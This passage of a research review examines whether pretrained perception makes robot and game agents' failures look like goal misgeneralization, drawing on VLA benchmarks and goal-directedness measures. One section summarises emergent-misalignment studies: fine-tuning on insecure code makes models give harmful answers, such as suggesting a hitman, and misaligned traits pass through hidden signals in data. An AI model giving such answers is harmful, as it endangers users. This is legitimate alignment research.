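| π0.5 | 20% | 31% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6% | 20% |

With the policies and instructions unchanged, removing one object from the table brought π0's mix close to the 78% and 79% that its two versions show in INT-ACT. This did not happen for the other policies. Without the old target, OpenVLA-OFT still failed to touch the right object in 68% of episodes, even though it wasn't carrying out the old task.

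The presence of a familiar alternative explains part of the disagreement, probably a large part for π0. The fine-tuning data may explain some of the rest, since BridgeV2 probably pairs its scenes with tasks less rigidly than LIBERO does. No one seems to have run the same policy on both benchmarks, so the two effects are hard to separate.

The mix of failures therefore depends on both the agent and the shift being tested. The VLA π0, for example, mostly fails at execution on one test and mostly does the wrong task on another.

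### The same word, two kinds of failure

INT-ACT's approach score would be more informative if every scene held two equally good candidates. Kurihara and Sunamoto (2026) used such a scene in *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion*. They tested GR00T N1.7 on two tasks from LIBERO's Spatial suite that share a scene, which is unusual for that suite. One task asks for the bowl on the stove and the other for the bowl on the wooden cabinet. They replaced the word for the stove or cabinet with synonyms that were absent from the training instructions.

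When the instruction used one of five synonyms for the cabinet, such as "dresser" or "sideboard", the arm approached the correct bowl in 223 of 250 episodes and never approached the other bowl. But it completed the task in only 169 episodes, compared with 50 out of 50 with the original wording. In 54 of the 81 failures, it had approached the correct bowl, and in the other 27 it approached neither. Synonyms for the stove reduced completions less, to 225 out of 250.

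Made-up words provide the control that INT-ACT lacks. They led the arm to the cabinet's bowl in only 4 of 150 episodes, so the synonyms must have worked because of their meaning. A third task fits this explanation badly, because real synonyms for "ramekin" led to success in 13% of episodes and made-up words in 71%.

As in the kitchen tests by Jang and colleagues, GR00T N1.7 had been trained on both tasks in the same scene, which probably helps explain why it still chose the right bowl.

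Rewording an instruction sometimes changes the policy's choice, too. The policy in *CoBoVLA* (2026) first translates an instruction into discrete codes and then acts on them, so its misunderstandings can be distinguished from clumsy movements. On LIBERO-Para, a set of reworded LIBERO instructions, when the codes were right, this policy succeeded at least 87.8% of the time on all but two tasks, and 75.1% and 80.5% of the time on those two. Most of the remaining errors came from the translation, often because the instruction called the cabinet a "sideboard" or "hutch". The word "sideboard" thus mainly causes this policy to misunderstand the instruction, while the other policy finds the right bowl but often fails to finish the task.

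### Other counts of choice and execution

*Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) describes a system that does much of the work of choosing the object for the policy. It finds the user's own cup, for example, and highlights it in the camera images. Failures despite correct highlighting made up 86.9% and 78.6% of all failures on two simulated benchmarks, but 40.8% on a third and 49.1% on a physical robot. In these failures, the arm often approached the highlighted object but then had trouble with a tight grasp, clutter or precise placement.

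Emukpere and colleagues' results for π0.5 vary just as much with the layout of their five-object task. When each object stayed within its own large region, 56% of failures ended with the gripper near the named object, compared with 11% when objects could be anywhere. The arm rarely grasped anything in either layout.

New instructions produce mostly wrong targets, according to Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*. They took OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 policies fine-tuned on the 40 standard LIBERO tasks and ran them on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 other tasks. One annotator then assigned a cause to each instruction that had failed at least once:

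| Cause | OpenVLA-OFT (73 instructions) | π0.5 (60 instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| Misread a phrase such as "the middle bowl" | 47% | 50% |
| Picked a wrong object that the instruction had named directly | 25% | 22% |
| Reached the right target but misjudged the movement | 23% | 22% |
| Abandoned the second step | 5% | 7% |

In the most common case, the arm took the bowl in the middle of the camera image instead of the one in the middle of the row. The labels apply to instructions, so an instruction that failed once counts as much as one that always failed. We therefore can't directly use the proportions as the share of failed episodes of each type. A single annotator assigned the labels, and nobody checked them.

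Kwon and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a physical arm after moving the robot's base. It failed in 68 of 90 pick-and-place trials, and every failure was a missed grasp. To correct this, a person watched a failure and wrote one sentence about how the movement should change, for example to go further down during a certain second. A language model turned the sentence into a small, brief adjustment, which the researchers added to the policy's movements. Successes rose from 22 to 84. The adjustment contained no information about which object to pick up, so the policy must already have been heading for the right one.

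## How robot training changes what the pretrained model knew

The conjecture assumes that a robot policy keeps the perception and language ability of the VLM it started from, but robot training may weaken these abilities. If training on recordings of robot arms and tables makes a model worse at recognizing a basketball, the policy may pick up a familiar cup because it can no longer identify the ball. This would look just like a goal failure, but the cause would be worse perception.

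Robot training could erase the VLM's pretrained knowledge, or leave it intact but produce an action module that doesn't use it. Shielding the VLM from robot training should prevent erasure but do little to make the action module use what the VLM knows. Experiments since late 2025 have found some cases of both problems.

### How the damage could happen

Each robot recording pairs many images and movements with a single instruction, so a policy can often ignore the instruction. In *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, Xu and colleagues argue that this imbalance also makes the VLM lose language ability, because training on the robot data does not reward keeping it. Machine-learning researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting.

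The action expert may make the forgetting worse. It usually starts from random weights, while the VLM it joins is already trained. Errors in the predicted movements produce gradients, which determine how each weight changes, and these pass back through the action expert into the VLM. Xu and colleagues argue in *APT* that an untrained action expert quickly learns to predict movements from images alone, and that its noisy gradients meanwhile corrupt the VLM's language features.

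Developers can protect the VLM by freezing it or by blocking the action expert's gradients from reaching it (knowledge insulation). They can also use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, or co-training, which mixes the robot data with ordinary questions about images. The drawback of co-training, as Xu and colleagues point out, is that anyone who fine-tunes the policy for a new task has to store and train on the extra data too.

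### Rewording the request

INT-ACT gives some evidence that policies lose language ability. Fang, Zhang and colleagues replaced the verbs in its four original tasks with less common wording and left the scenes alone:

| Policy | Approached the right object, before and after | Succeeded, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 100% → 52.1% | 39.6% → 29.2% |
| π0, fine-tuned | 99.0% → 88.9% | 47.6% → 38.5% |
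| π0, fine-tuned with paraphrases | 98.6% → 98.6% | 56.6% → 45.1% |
| π0, BridgeV2 only | 100% → 99.3% | 68.1% → 58.0% |
| Magma | 96.5% → 90.6% | 29.2% → 27.1% |

With the original verbs, SpatialVLA always reached the right object, even in episodes it went on to fail. Changing the verbs was enough to make it miss the object in nearly half of its episodes, and only about a third of its failures then came after it had approached the right object.

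Training on paraphrased instructions corrected π0's approach rate for new verbs, but its success rate still fell by 11.5 percentage points. The training did not help when instructions described objects by their appearance. On those tasks, success fell from 70.5% to 41.3% with paraphrase training and from 59.8% to 43.1% without it.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues gave the original PaliGemma, the VLM inside π0, the same kinds of request as simple questions about the instructions and objects. It showed considerable understanding, so the knowledge was available before robot training. But answering a question and moving an arm use different outputs, so this test can't establish whether robot training erased the knowledge or the action expert never learned to use it.

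### Placing a cube on the right emoji

*How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test for erasure. A simulated arm must pick up a cube and place it on whichever of three cards shows the emoji described in the instruction. Emojis are common in web data, but fewer than 5% of the concepts they depict appear in the task descriptions of Open X-Embodiment. A policy that picks the right card for an unfamiliar emoji must therefore have got the knowledge from its VLM. PaliGemma's own descriptions identified about 89% of the held-out test emojis.

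Zhang, Yang and colleagues score the choice of card separately from the movement:

overall success = execution rate × recognition rate

The execution rate is how often the cube ends up on any of the cards, and the recognition rate is how often that card is the right one. Guessing would give a recognition rate of about one in three.

Their standard policy used the π0 design. They trained it for 80,000 steps on 913,000 robot recordings, then on 500 demonstrations of the emoji task, using a separate set of emojis. It moved the cube well but often chose the wrong card, especially for emojis it had not practised. When they skipped the robot recordings and fine-tuned PaliGemma directly on the 500 demonstrations, recognition rose above 90%, but the policy took longer to learn the movement.

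As an invented example, suppose two policies each place the cube on some card in 90% of trials, but one recognizes 90% of emojis and the other 50%. The first policy fails in 19 of 100 trials, and 9 of those failures (47%) involve the wrong card. The second fails in 55, and 45 of those (82%) involve the wrong card. Poorer recognition has raised both the number of failures that look like goal failures and their share of all failures, whereas in the conjecture that share rises because perception improves.

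A neat placement on the wrong card is a goal failure under the behavioural definition. Under the stricter definition, it's a capability failure if the policy can no longer tell the emojis apart. The success of the directly fine-tuned PaliGemma doesn't show whether the policy still can, because PaliGemma was fine-tuned from undamaged weights.

Most of the loss seems to occur during the long robot pretraining. Fine-tuning the standard policy with LoRA, or training only its action expert, raised recognition slightly. Using LoRA from the start preserved recognition much better, but the policy then needed more fine-tuning to learn even this simple movement. Co-training on images and text improved results without that drawback. So did pretraining on more varied robot data, which suggests robot training needn't be harmful.

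### Shielding the VLM from robot training

If corrupting gradients were the main cause of poor instruction following, blocking them should help a lot. Xu and colleagues tested this while also varying whether the action expert had a first stage of training on images and movements alone. The 56% and 84% success rates with unfamiliar objects, reported earlier, come from the versions that let gradients reach the VLM. The full comparison is more informative:

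| Gradients reach the VLM | Action expert pretrained | Familiar objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 88% | 56% | 66% | 34% |
| No | No | 90% | 58% | 40% | 40% |
| No | Yes | 96% | 74% | 90% | 62% |
| Yes | Yes | 98% | 84% | 92% | 58% |

Blocking the gradients alone barely changed success with new objects and made success with new containers much less likely. Pretraining the action expert helped in every test, including those with the gradients blocked. The two versions with blocked gradients had the same visual encoder and language model, which the robot data could not alter, so the difference between them must come from how the action expert learned to use the VLM's features.

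This is evidence that much of the problem came from training rather than from limits on what the encoder could represent. It also counts against part of Xu and colleagues' explanation, since protecting the VLM from corruption helped so little. An action expert that relies on images can ignore the instruction no matter how well the VLM encodes it.

Success with familiar objects was already 90%, so general skill had little room to improve, but some of the gain could still come from grasping unfamiliar objects better.

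Pretraining may also help for reasons other than shortcuts, partly by giving the action module any sensible starting point. *LA4VLA* (2026) does the reverse of APT's first stage by masking the images and training the model to predict movements from instructions and the robot's own state. It also reports consistent gains on later tasks.

APT is only a partial remedy. On LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO that swaps objects' positions or asks for a different object in the scene, APT's best version succeeded in 27% of episodes on average, while OpenVLA and π0 succeeded in none. LangForce, which Lian and colleagues developed to make policies use language, succeeded in about 21% of episodes that asked for a different object, compared with 1% for π0.5. But when the objects swapped places and the instruction stayed the same, LangForce succeeded in 7% of episodes and π0.5 in 21%. Relying more on words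 had apparently made LangForce worse at adapting to the layout.

Xu and colleagues gave π0.5 two familiar jobs on a physical robot: putting items in a storage box and closing it, and moving an object to a container. π0.5 followed the instructions well when given them one after the other, even in new wording. When a single instruction asked for both jobs, it nearly always failed, typically by trying to put all the objects in the box. It evidently still had the language ability to follow each request, so erasure of that ability is a poor explanation for this failure.

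Freezing can hurt performance in ways that the APT experiments don't show. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned several VLMs into robot policies by adding a very small action module. Freezing the visual encoder cut success on SimplerEnv from 48.0% to 24.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 55.3% to 13.3% for PaliGemma. Freezing the word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word at the input, changed success by no more than three percentage points.

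The frozen encoders seem to have lacked details that control requires. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained another VLM's encoder to predict movements from BridgeV2's real camera images, then froze it and trained the robot policy. Success rose from 27.6% to 45.7%. When they froze the encoder during the extra training too, success was only 28.0%. The extra training used only real images, so unfamiliarity with simulated ones can't explain the difference. As with encoders in reinforcement learning, moderate changes seem to work better than none or very large ones.

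Gerigk and colleagues cite a LIBERO-Para finding that freezing a VLM can reduce task performance without improving language generalization. Freezing the VLM may therefore lead to fewer recognition failures but more execution failures, so the overall success rate could rise or fall.

### Making the visual cue unreliable

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) record which task the policy chose separately from whether it succeeded, which makes their remedy easier to interpret. They took two tasks from LIBERO's Spatial suite and showed each from its own camera angle during training, so a policy could identify the task without using the instruction. In the test, they paired each instruction with the other task's angle and counted how often the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl.

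Their remedy, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that tries to guess the task from the image features. Training improves the classifier's guesses and, at the same time, changes the visual layers to make guessing harder. The features that reveal the task keep shifting, so the instruction becomes the steadier guide. These are the averages over three seeds when the two camera angles differed most:

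| Policy | Followed the camera angle, before and after | Completed the instructed task, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 99% → 0% | 0% → 48% |
| π0.5 | 100% → 28% | 0% → 28% |
| MiniVLA | 100% → 0% | 0% → 26% |
| SmolVLA | 0% → 0% | 10% → 73% |
| SmolVLA, random action expert | 17% → 0% | 4% → 64% |

Without scrubbing, nearly all of π0's failures were attempts at the wrong task. With scrubbing, π0 still failed in about half of the episodes, but never by attempting the wrong task. The pretrained model, demonstrations and test were the same in both cases. On familiar pairings of instruction and angle, π0 succeeded 70% of the time without scrubbing and 69% with it.

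π0.5 was less reliable. Scrubbing worked for two seeds, but the third still followed the camera angle about 90% of the time, and average success on familiar pairings fell from 66% to 45%. Gerigk and colleagues also chose the strength of the method for each policy partly by its success on the mismatched pairings. The results therefore show that suitable training can remove the shortcut, but they probably overstate what a developer could achieve without access to the test conditions.

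Scrubbing changes the visual features, so the encoder isn't fixed in this test, but a simple classifier trained afterwards could still identify the task from those features. The information about the camera angle remained, but the policy no longer acted on it.

Gerigk and colleagues compared two untreated SmolVLA policies with the same VLM but different action experts. SmolVLA normally freezes its VLM and visual encoder, so robot training can't erase anything in them. In RoboTwin, another simulator, the researchers paired the colour of the background with the side on which the robot should place a block. When they reversed the pairing, the policy with a random action expert followed the background in every episode, while the policy with the usual pretrained action expert never did.

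Wrong-goal behaviour can therefore arise without any damage to the VLM. But SmolVLA with the pretrained action expert still completed the instructed task in only 5% of those episodes. Its starting weights had changed the kind of failure, and success rose to 86% only after scrubbing.

Making the policy attend to the words isn't enough either. Gerigk and colleagues directly penalized attention to the image. By their measure, this made language the dominant influence on the action features, but π0 still followed the camera angle in 68% of episodes.

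The choice of VLM also matters. Gerigk and colleagues put several VLMs into the SmolVLA design and trained them on the same demonstrations. The version with PaliGemma was the most prone to the shortcut. The version with Qwen2.5-VL also followed the camera angle often, even though Qwen2.5-VL had the best average score on general VLM benchmarks, so a better general model did not reliably give a policy with better goals.

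### Starting from a VLM or from random weights

These experiments compare different ways of training a pretrained model. To test whether pretraining itself shifts failures towards the goal type, a study needs a policy trained from random weights on the same robot data. Several studies from 2026 include such a policy.

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, started policies either from Qwen3-VL-4B or from scratch and kept the inputs and robot training the same. They used two kinds of action module, a small network and a larger action expert like π0's. Average success was:

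| Benchmark | Small module, from scratch | Small module, VLM | Action expert, from scratch | Action expert, VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 66.6% | 92.4% | 68.6% | 91.8% |
| SimplerEnv | 19.4% | 45.8% | 28.9% | 50.5% |
| RoboCasa | 20.3% | 49.5% | 30.1% | 51.7% |

Starting from the VLM removed between 30% and 77% of the failures, depending on the benchmark and the module. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also report that policies trained from scratch did far worse on SimplerEnv and on CALVIN, a benchmark that requires completing several tasks in a row. *StarVLA-α* (2026) trains one policy for several benchmarks at once. With random initialization, its success rate was 77.5% on LIBERO but only 24.8% on the tasks for one of SimplerEnv's two robots.

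Lin and colleagues' other experiments suggest that the pretrained features are worth preserving. They first trained the VLM to answer questions about locating objects, then turned it into a robot policy. On RoboCasa, this extra step raised success from 49.5% to 50.4% when they used LoRA but lowered it to 45.0% when they trained every weight. With full training, the VLM learned the question task better but lost more of its general ability.

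Pretraining on robot recordings raised RoboCasa success from 49.5% to 52.0% with full training and 54.0% with LoRA. This doesn't contradict the emoji results, because RoboCasa mostly tests skill at handling household objects, which robot recordings teach, while the emoji task depends on knowledge the recordings don't contain. Co-training, which adds image questions to the robot data, raised success to 53.2% with full training but lowered it to 52.4% with LoRA.

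All these comparisons with random weights report success rates, which are good evidence that VLM pretraining makes robot policies more competent but don't show how many of the remaining failures were attempts at the wrong task. The emoji test and the task-scrubbing experiments do measure the choice of target, but they vary the robot training or the VLM instead of replacing the VLM's weights with random ones. No study seems to have measured the choice of target in a comparison with random weights, or to have added a policy with a pretrained visual encoder and no language pretraining, which would separate the effect of better vision from that of language.

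Such a comparison looks feasible, at least in LIBERO, because a policy trained from scratch that completes two-thirds of the tasks in LIBERO-Long is competent enough for researchers to see which task it carries out when the instruction changes.

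## Why a proxy built from semantic features looks like a coherent goal

Anyone who sorts an agent's failures has to decide which ones look like the pursuit of a goal. This is easier when the mistakes share a theme people can name, such as going to the wrong animal. Pretraining gives an agent features that match many such themes, so its mistakes may look more purposeful than those of an agent trained from scratch, even if both follow equally simple rules.

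### Two rules in the same field

Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching a cow, and every training level has one brown cow in a green field. On a scale from 0 to 255, the cow's pixels have a red value of 150 and the grass's have 90, so an agent trained from scratch could learn to walk towards the highest red value in view. An agent with a pretrained encoder might instead learn to approach the nearest animal. Both rules lead to the cow in every training level, so they earn the same reward.

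A tester now adds one object to each level, closer to the agent than the cow is. With these invented figures, the two rules lead to different places:

| Added object | Its red value | "Highest red value" leads to | "Nearest animal" leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| White sheep | 230 | Sheep | Sheep |
| Black sheep | 30 | Cow | Sheep |
| Poppy | 200 | Poppy | Cow |
| White boulder | 220 | Boulder | Cow |
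| Black boulder | 40 | Cow | Cow |

The pretrained agent makes two errors, both with sheep, and an observer could probably guess its rule from them. The observer could then predict how the agent would respond to untested objects. It should approach a goat but not a cart. The from-scratch agent makes three errors with no obvious theme. It approaches a white sheep but not a black one, and it walks up to a flower. It might also head for the horizon under an orange sunset, and someone who saw only that error would probably conclude that its vision had failed.

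Yet the red-value rule predicts every choice the from-scratch agent makes. Those choices look random only to an observer who thinks in terms of animals and flowers. Similarly, some of the maze agents' choices between gems and lines made little sense until the researchers considered colour channels.

This could bias a count of failures. Suppose a labeller records a goal failure when the agent goes to the wrong animal, and a perceptual failure when it goes to a plant or a rock. One of the from-scratch agent's three errors would then count as a goal failure, as would both of the pretrained agent's two errors. Pretraining would seem to have shifted failures towards the goal type, even though both agents followed a proxy throughout.

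The difference is in the agent's behavior as well as in how an observer interprets it. A rule about animals gives the same result for black sheep and white sheep, at noon and at dusk, provided the encoder recognizes them, while a rule about red values picks out different targets as the light changes. An agent that follows the animal rule will therefore pursue the same wrong thing in more situations.

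Agents trained from scratch can also learn proxies that are easy to name. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests. It earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes reversed that ratio. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

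"Collect keys" describes the agent's behaviour well, but not perfectly. The game shows the collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them. Its proxy was apparently closer to "go to things that look like keys on the screen". Nobody could have noticed the difference from its behaviour in the maze alone.

### The nearest animal in Minecraft

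*STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) combined two pretrained models for the video game Minecraft into an agent that made almost the same mistake as the agent in the field. VPT had learned from 70,000 hours of video to predict players' mouse and keyboard actions. MineCLIP had learned from web videos and their transcripts to give matching clips and texts similar features.

To make VPT follow goals, the researchers picked a later moment in each gameplay recording and summarized the 16 frames up to it with MineCLIP. They then trained VPT to predict the actions that led to that moment, given the summary. The resulting agent, STEVE-1, could take a video clip as its goal. A separate small model turned written instructions into the same kind of summary.

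When shown a video of somebody punching a cow, STEVE-1 might run to the nearest animal and punch that instead. Its developers list this kind of overgeneralization among its most common mistakes and relate it to goal misgeneralization. They also point out that overgeneralizing helps when there is no cow nearby and hurts when there is one.

Lifshitz and colleagues believe the agent's broad generalization probably comes from MineCLIP's features. That is plausible, since the policy receives nearly the same goal for punching a cow and punching a sheep if clips of the two have similar summaries. But then the failure may not be a goal failure in the stricter sense, because an agent whose goal summary omits the species lacks the information to choose the right animal. The case for a goal failure is much stronger if the summary includes the species and the policy doesn't use it, but the anecdote fits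 either explanation.

The researchers also noticed that misgeneralization decreased with more training data, though they did not measure this. When asked to look up and punch a tree for wood, a version trained on less data often looked into the air and punched nothing, while one trained on more data walked to a tree first. Punching the air looks more like a capability failure than the pursuit of a different goal, so the example is weak evidence about whether errors like "nearest animal" become rarer with more data.

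They did fine-tune one version of the policy from random weights. It collected dirt fairly well but could not find and chop down trees. However, it also received its goals from MineCLIP, and the comparison covered only how much each version collected and how far it travelled, so we can't tell whether the pretrained versions punched the wrong animal more often.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

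Experiments on language models give more direct evidence that concepts a model already has can lead it to apply a narrow lesson widely. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security hole. The model's rate of harmful answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code rose from 0% to 20%. One answer suggested a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband. With GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

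Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the same insecure code after changing the user's messages to ask for it explicitly, for purposes such as teaching. These models did not become broadly misaligned in the same way. Since the code was the same, they suggest that the apparent intent behind it makes the difference. "Write code with holes in it" and "be an assistant who harms users" both fit the original training examples, but only the second applies to a question about a marriage.

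Base models, which are pretrained but not later trained to be helpful or safe, also showed the effect when the researchers embedded the questions in a coding task. Safety training therefore can't be the only cause.

The most direct test is in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), which studied a 14-billion-parameter model. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf ran the same responses through the model twice, once after a prompt that presented the speaker as reckless and once after one that presented the speaker as cautious. Because the responses were identical, the differences in the model's features reflected who was supposedly speaking. These differences lay in largely the same few directions across four unrelated domains, including medicine and code.

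Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's features throughout a fine-tune that normally causes broad misalignment. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

This is strong evidence that a representation of character existed before the harmful training and that the training had its effects through it. But the model had already been trained to follow instructions, so the representation may not have come from pretraining. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so Nadaf may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character. Removing them after the fine-tune instead eliminated just 36% of the misalignment.

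Two other studies connect the effect more closely to pretraining. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal response to a test question, measured before the narrow fine-tuning, could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This worked for both the purely pretrained model and the instruction-tuned one.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, identified features that the harmful fine-tuning strengthens, such as those for sarcasm and manipulation. Strengthening single features in aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers also searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on the stories did not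 reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from them did. Evidently, fine-tuning on a concept reliably causes misalignment only when the training data ties the concept to the assistant's own answers.

A narrow fine-tune may leave a model's concepts mostly intact. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested this on a 70-billion-parameter model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Adding a direction associated with honesty, taken from the model before that fine-tuning, reduced misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method.

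Training can change a model's general character even when a narrower change would do. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites an argument by Soligo and colleagues that the broad solution is easier for training to find. This resembles the argument about available features in vision. Using a concept the model already has can be the easiest way to fit the data, even if that concept covers far more than the data do.

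Other results make the effect look less clear. In Nadaf's fine-tunes on code, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. Betley and colleagues' account predicts the reverse. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but that this was largely due to differences in response length. Training data can also cause misalignment without containing anything a person would recognize as malicious. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes how number sequences written by a misaligned model can make another model misaligned, even after the researchers remove numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

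Emergent misalignment is also a poor example of a wrong goal. Betley and colleagues call the harmful behaviour diffuse and not goal-directed, and they distinguish it from goal misgeneralization. It is still relevant here because it shows how a model can apply what it learned on one topic to all the others through a shared concept, whether or not the result counts as a goal.

### What "it has a goal" can mean

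The statement that an agent's goal is to reach the nearest animal could be any of three claims:

- **Description:** the agent's behaviour fits the pursuit of that goal.
- **Prediction:** assuming the goal predicts new behaviour better than an account without goals does.
- **Representation:** the agent represents the goal internally and acts as it does because those actions lead there.

Any behaviour can easily be described as pursuing a goal, because it is optimal for a reward function that rewards exactly that behaviour. Shah and colleagues therefore look for a non-trivial task on which the agent scores nearly as well as possible.

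In one example, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten worked sums, each with two unknown values that the model had to ask for. Gopher then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked for 6 + 2, which has none, it first asked "What's 6?". Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. That description fits what Gopher did and predicts what it would do with 5 + 3, but a habit of copying the format of the examples would explain the behavior equally well.

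Describing the CoinRun agent's goal as "go right" correctly predicted that it would pass through the permeable wall, but it is doubtful that the network represented that goal. The network's estimate of future reward is an obvious place to look for a represented goal, and that estimate favoured stopping at the wall.

### Testing a goal against a reflex

In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed a way to test the prediction claim by comparing goals with goalless "devices". A policy that replays a memorized movement would be a device. Langosco and colleagues built their definition of goal misgeneralization on this comparison.

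The comparison needs a list of possible goals. In Langosco and colleagues' grid world, the list had one entry for each square the agent could reach. That is easy for a small grid, but they acknowledge that a useful list is generally hard to define. The five levels in the field show why the list matters. Suppose its only goal is "reach the nearest animal", and an agent with that goal follows it 90% of the time. A crude device could be a coin flip between the cow and the added object.

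The pretrained agent's five choices all fit the goal, so their probability is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, under the goal and 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, under the coin. That is a ratio of about 19 to 1 in favor of the goal. The from-scratch agent's choices fit the goal in only two levels, so their probability under the goal is 0.9² × 0.1³, or about 0.0008, and the ratio is about 39 to 1 in favor of the coin. The test would classify the pretrained agent as goal-directed and the from-scratch agent as a device.

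If we add "reach the highest red value" to the list and give the two goals equal weight, both agents count as goal-directed by the same margin, about 9 to 1, even though neither agent has changed. People tend to list goals they can name, so the formal test can share the human labeller's bias.

The test has another weakness in this example, because a coin flip is too easy to beat. A reflex that turns the agent towards animals would predict the pretrained agent's choices as well as any goal would. A fence between the agent and the sheep, with a gap to one side, could distinguish the two. An agent that pursues the sheep should walk away from the sheep to reach the gap, whereas the reflex would press the agent against the fence. Good semantic features don't guarantee the detour, since a reflex can use them as easily as a plan can.

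Matt MacDermott and colleagues take a different baseline in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They ask how much better one can predict an agent's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given goal, to whatever degree fits best, than by guessing uniformly. For repeated choices between two objects, of which only one serves the goal, an agent that picks that object with probability *p* above one half gets a score in bits of

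1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

An agent that always picks the option the goal favors scores 1, one that picks it 90% of the time scores about 0.53, and one that picks at random scores 0. The measure is graded, so it suits agents with weak or mixed preferences. But someone still has to supply the goal or a set of candidates. The red-value agent also scores as highly for its rule as the pretrained agent does for "nearest animal".

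Neither measure accounts for what the agent could have done. Tom Everitt and colleagues come closer in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), where they measure how fully a model uses its capabilities towards a goal given in its instructions. They estimate those capabilities from subtasks, then compare the model's results with what the capabilities should allow. Most of the models they tested fell short.

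The same idea would help with the cow. Suppose the agent can tell a cow from a sheep in 95% of tests and reaches a lone animal in 90%. It should then reach the cow in about 86% of levels that also contain a sheep. If it does so in only half, lack of ability doesn't explain the difference. This would be useful evidence for a goal failure in the stricter sense, although the agent could also be using those abilities poorly, and the shortfall doesn't show which other goal, if any, it pursued.

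None of these behavioural tests can establish the representation claim. To establish it, researchers would need to change the suspected goal inside the agent and see whether its actions change to match, including its detours around fences. Nadaf's experiment has this form, but the directions it changed represent a kind of speaker rather than a goal, and an agent can be reckless without aiming at anything.

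### Reading too much into a name

A sceptic could object that people see purpose wherever they can name a pattern. They may think a robot wants a sheep when it moves smoothly towards one, but think it is broken when it moves just as smoothly towards a bright patch of wall. On this view, pretrained agents make errors in categories that people happen to use, and their wrong goals are no more coherent than those of agents without pretrained perception.

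Research on emergent misalignment gives the objection some support. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Gupta and colleagues that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. To test how much the label predicts, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets each and compared the usual misalignment rate with changes in eight separate behaviours, such as deception and flattery.

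The rate tracked the overall amount of change well, with a correlation of 0.84, but was much less informative about which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase. "Misaligned" is therefore a fair summary of how much a model has changed, but it doesn't reliably predict what the model will do next. A proxy such as "nearest animal" could predict behaviour just as poorly when tested on goats, dogs and statues of cows.

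The usual reply is that prediction is what matters for risk. If "nearest animal" correctly predicts that a farm robot will approach the neighbour's dog, the operator has to prepare for that, whatever is going on inside the robot. This reply is convincing for situations similar to those already tested. It also answers the worry that "goal" is too grand a word, since the operator could call the behaviour a tendency and take the same precautions.

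The reply is weaker in new situations, because a goal and a reflex that have produced the same behavior in every test so far can still produce different behavior later. If a fence stands between the robot and the dog, a robot with only a reflex to move toward the dog stops at the fence, while one with the goal of reaching it may find the gate. To predict what the robot will do there, the operator needs to know more than which object attracts it.

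A proxy that people can name may be safer. A tester who suspects that the agent is pursuing the nearest animal can check by putting one goat in a level, and can start correcting it with a few levels that contain sheep. Testers would be unlikely to think of testing the red-value agent at sunset. But the animal proxy also keeps working in light, weather and fields where the red-value agent merely gets lost, so it has more chances to do harm before anyone corrects it.

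## Misread inputs and wrong objectives in language-model agents

Language-model agents, which act through tools, code or a screen over many steps, have usually had far more general pretraining than robot policies. If the conjecture holds, they should seldom misread their inputs, and many of their remaining failures should come from skilfully pursuing the wrong goal. This is hard to test against the natural comparison, an equivalent agent trained from scratch, because a model trained only on online shopping episodes, for example, couldn't read the shopper's request.

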